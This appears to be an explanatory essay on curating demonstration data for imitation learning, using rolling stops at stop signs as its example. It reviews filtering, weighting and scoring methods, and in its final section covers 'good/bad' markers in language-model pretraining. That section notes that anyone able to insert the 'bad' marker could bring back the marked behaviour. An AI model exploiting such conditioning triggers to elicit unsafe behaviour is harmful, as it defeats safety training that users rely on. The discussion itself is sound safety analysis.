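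Dropping only the rolling stops works in both places and keeps the rest of the drivers' behaviour, including on icy bends. The engineer needs a rule or a label that identifies a rolling stop, and has to drop the whole approach, because if only the last second is deleted, the policy still learns to arrive too fast to stop. For a policy with memory, setting the weight of those moments to zero is better than cutting them out, because it keeps the sequence intact.

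An engineer who can recognise rolling stops but doesn't know who was driving can filter whole drives. With ten stop signs per drive, discarding every drive that contains a rolling stop would remove 35% of the data, including 18% of the careful drivers' drives. Discarding only drives with three or more rolling stops would remove about 99% of the habitual drivers' drives and almost none of the others, leaving rolling stops at 2.0% of the signs in the remaining data.

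All these figures assume that the flags are right. If the engineer finds only fifteen of the twenty drivers, either dropping or marking those fifteen leaves a rate of 5.4%.

### What exclusion costs

Excluding people also shrinks the dataset. The best evidence on the cost comes from the original Robomimic study, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. It includes the square-nut recordings by three graded pairs of operators, which Beliaev and colleagues later used, and a separate set by one proficient operator. The table gives the success rates of cloned policies in per cent, with and without a memory of earlier states:

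| Training data | Recordings | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 100 | 66.0 | 58.7 |
| Better and worse | 200 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Better and okay | 200 | 74.0 | 56.7 |
| Okay and worse | 200 | 55.3 | 28.7 |
| All six people | 300 | 78.0 | 52.7 |
| Proficient operator, half the data | 100 | 67.3 | – |
| Proficient operator, all the data | 200 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

For the policy with memory, success was twelve points lower when training used only the better pair's recordings than when it used everyone's. Adding the worse pair's 100 recordings to the better pair's raised success by 7.3 points, while a second 100 recordings from the proficient operator raised it by 16.7. A weak recording therefore helped a little under half as much as a good one, which is a reason to keep it if nothing better is available. Each figure is an average of three runs, scored at the best point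 in training, so differences of a few points may be chance.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) cites the same study as showing that removing the lowest-quality demonstrations can significantly improve a policy. That is true of the policy without memory, which did six points better when trained on the better pair alone than on all six people, but not of the policy with memory. This may be because memory lets a policy infer whose style it is following, so it doesn't have to average a hesitant operator's actions with a decisive one's. The same ability would also help it preserve an individual operator's habits.

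A rough formula from Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, shows why the answer varies. If the engineer keeps $k$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the policy's error is approximately

$$\mathcal{E}(k)\approx\bar\sigma^2(k)+\frac{C\,d}{kT},$$

where $\bar\sigma^2(k)$ is how much the remaining demonstrators' actions vary in the same state, $d$ is the complexity of the policy and $C$ is a constant. Removing erratic people lowers the first term and raises the second. Exclusion pays when the discarded data are very noisy or when the policy needs little data.

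The task matters for the same reason. On an easier Robomimic task, putting a can in a bin, the policy with memory already succeeded 99.3% of the time with the better pair's recordings, so more data could hardly help. Sojib and colleagues used their own score to remove the worst half of several datasets. On the square nut task, a policy given the objects' positions improved only from 87% to 90%, and keeping the half that people graded highest gave 85%. On recordings of the same task by fifteen novices, which were longer and full of trial and error, removing half raised success from 44% to 79%. They also fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on a few recordings from each of five older adults, and discarding 40% of the recordings raised average success at opening a microwave from 15% to 38%. A pretrained model has less to learn from each new recording, so losing some does less harm.

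These studies measured only task success, and they excluded the clumsy demonstrators. Excluding people lowers task success more when those with the unsafe habit are skilled. Removing the worse pair of demonstrators from the full square-nut dataset lowered the success rate of the policy with memory by 4.0 points, but removing the better pair lowered it by 22.7. An engineer who drops skilled drivers for rolling through stop signs should expect a loss closer to the second figure, which is a strong argument for removing only the rolling stops and keeping the rest of those drivers' data.

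### Scoring recordings instead of people

Several methods published in 2026 score trajectories or single actions, so they don't need demonstrators to be named or flagged. Their scores can serve directly as weights in the cloning loss. It is unclear whether these methods would lower the weight of an unsafe action that is smooth and successful.

Kulkarni and colleagues score smoothness, on the theory that skilled movement is smooth. Their spectral arc length takes the speed of the robot's hand over time, breaks it into frequencies and measures how long and jagged the resulting curve is. Their trajectory-envelope distance fits a smooth curve to each part of the movement between openings and closings of the gripper, and measures how far the hand strayed from it. An engineer can keep the smoothest recordings or give each trajectory $\tau$ the weight

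$$w(\tau)=e^{-\lambda q(\tau)},$$

where $q(\tau)$ is its roughness. They chose $\lambda$ so that a recording near the smooth end of the range counts ten times as much as one near the rough end.

On a two-armed Robomimic task, a policy trained on the smoothest 50 of 300 recordings succeeded 55% of the time, against 39% for one trained on all 300. On the square-nut task, the full dataset did marginally better, at 76% against 75% for the better of the two scores. A real robot pushed a block correctly in 22 of 25 trials after training on half of 200 recordings, and in 17 of 25 after training on all of them.

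A later audit, *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026), casts doubt on what the scores measure. On the can task, spectral arc length ranked a random recording by a better operator above one by a worse operator 95.2% of the time, but preferring the shorter recording did so 95.7% of the time. Among recordings of nearly equal length, the score's accuracy fell to 62.8%, and there were so few of these recordings that even this result could be due to chance.

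Bassi also tried the scores on 3,900 machine-generated attempts, all of the same length, of which 18.4% succeeded. Envelope distance gave the failures better scores. Robots that failed tended to hover, which a smooth curve follows easily, while successful ones made large, committed movements. A policy cloned from the half with the best envelope scores succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random half and 89% for the successful attempts alone. However, Kulkarni and colleagues intended the score for data from which failures have already been removed, and Bassi had to rebuild it from its description. The effect of filtering also depends on the type of policy. Filtering by jerk, a cruder measure of abrupt movement, made no clear difference to the cloned policy but nearly doubled the success rate of a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise.

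None of these measures would penalise a rolling stop, and like the score examined in *CuraEval*, they would probably favour drivers who don't stop.

Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, object to discarding whole trajectories, because a poor one may contain good parts. Their method scores short windows of movement by synergy, meaning how few coordinated patterns are enough to describe everything that the joints and controls did. Let $R^2_n$ be the share of the variation in a window that the best $n$ patterns explain. The synergy level is the average

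$$\zeta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R^2_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of patterns that explain everything. If one pattern explains 90% of a movement, two explain 97% and three explain all of it, $\zeta$ is 0.96. For a less coordinated movement with shares of 40%, 75% and 100%, it is 0.72.

A second network turns the window scores into a reward for each action, and the policy then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

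Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run reward expected after the action and $V(s)$ is the value of the state, so actions expected to lead to more coordinated movement get more weight. With $\beta=3$, the setting Tanaka and colleagues used, an action whose $Q(s,a)$ is 0.5 above $V(s)$ gets a weight of 4.5, and one whose $Q(s,a)$ is 0.5 below gets a weight of 0.22.

Compared with cloning without memory, SynIL raised success from 24.0% to 49.3% on the square nut and from 56.7% to 94.0% on the can. In the original study, cloning with memory reached 78.0% and 100% on the same two datasets without weighting, so choosing a better kind of policy helped more than scoring the data. Tanaka and colleagues also tuned one setting using true rewards from other tasks, which an engineer with unlabelled recordings would not have.

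The SynIL paper acknowledges that a repeated failure can be well coordinated. A habit can be too, because practice makes it regular. SynIL might even directly penalise stopping. Its score includes a bonus for varied movement, to avoid rewarding a robot that does nothing, and a car waiting at a line would earn little of that bonus.

Language critiques are more adaptable. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each recorded action in a few phrases that cover task progress, whether the action was good and how to correct it. Hand-written rules map measurements, such as the distance to an object, to these phrases. A small language model learns to predict the description from the state and action. The policy then clones expert recordings, with an extra penalty when its own action makes the expert's description less likely.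 The poor recordings teach the language model what bad actions look like, but the policy never copies them.

On a task of putting a lid on a box, critiques raised the success rate of a simple cloned policy from 54.8% to 80.4%. Gains were smaller on most of the other seven tasks, and rival methods did better on some. Yang and colleagues also tested two tasks without a separate expert set, instead treating any run of consecutive actions that the rules classed as good as expert data. On the box task, requiring two such actions in a row gave a set that was 32.9% expert, and critiques raised success from 50.0% to 71.3%. Requiring ten gave a set that was 86.8% expert, and critiques raised success from 84.7% to 94.0%.

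As published, the critiques would miss a rolling stop, because none of the phrases concerns safety and a rolling car is making progress. An engineer could add a rule that checks whether the car stopped before the line. Relying on a general-purpose model instead would be risky. When Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the descriptions, they matched the rules on whether an action was good only 46.1% of the time, and the simple policy did no better with them than with shuffled descriptions.

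If the engineer has only a judgement of each whole trajectory, a method can try to use it to weight each decision separately. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* does this for tutoring software and hospital records, and reports better results than with one weight per trajectory. Mixing in poor trajectories without any ranking made results worse. The ranking still has to reflect safety, so it can't be based on outcomes alone, because a drive full of rolling stops usually ends without an accident.

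### Markers in language models

Language model developers face the same choice on a larger scale, because ordinary pretraining clones the people who wrote the training text by predicting their next word. In 2023, Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested labelling in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used automatic scorers to rate sentences for offensive language or personal information, and lines of code for breaches of a style guide. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one and pretrained small models on the result. With the marker set to "good", the models produced up to ten times less undesirable content than ordinary ones, even when prompts were designed to provoke it, and performed as well on other tasks. The researchers preferred this method to the others they tried, which included deleting low-scoring text.

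Maini, Goyal and colleagues later combined markers on harmful text with three other measures in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Together, the four measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this doesn't show how much the markers contributed.

A marker can also pick out one trait instead of a whole author. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on Spanish replies in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish at the start of each training example. When the instruction was dropped after training, the model replied in English but still in capitals. The driving equivalent would be to mark a driver's data "this driver rolls through signs" and still learn the rest of that driver's skill.

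Labelling leaves the marked behaviour in the model. A conditional policy that fits its training data well must reproduce the bad examples when the marker is "bad", just as the driving policy rolls through 60% of signs when the marker is "suspect". The planted cues in Clarke and colleagues' experiments had the same effect. Anyone who can write the marker into a model's input may therefore bring the behaviour back. Deleting the data is safer in this respect, although a model may still learn the behaviour from examples the filter missed.

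Blocking access to the marker may not be enough, because the preceding text is also evidence about what kind of author is writing. A car with a memory of its recent driving has a similar problem. Fewer than one in a thousand of the careful drivers' ten-sign drives contain three or more rolling stops, so the training data include almost no examples of a "good" marker combined with such a record. If the car does roll through three signs, its recent behaviour may outweigh the marker, and it may start driving like someone who habitually rolls through stop signs. Hiding the car's record at earlier signs from the policy would prevent this, but the policy would also lose whatever else it used that memory for.

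Passengers can't change a car's marker, so deliberate misuse is less of a concern than with a chatbot. The engineer can also run the policy in a simulator with the marker set to "suspect" and compare its driving with the "good" version at the same junctions. Any differences show what the flagged drivers do differently, including habits nobody had thought to look for.
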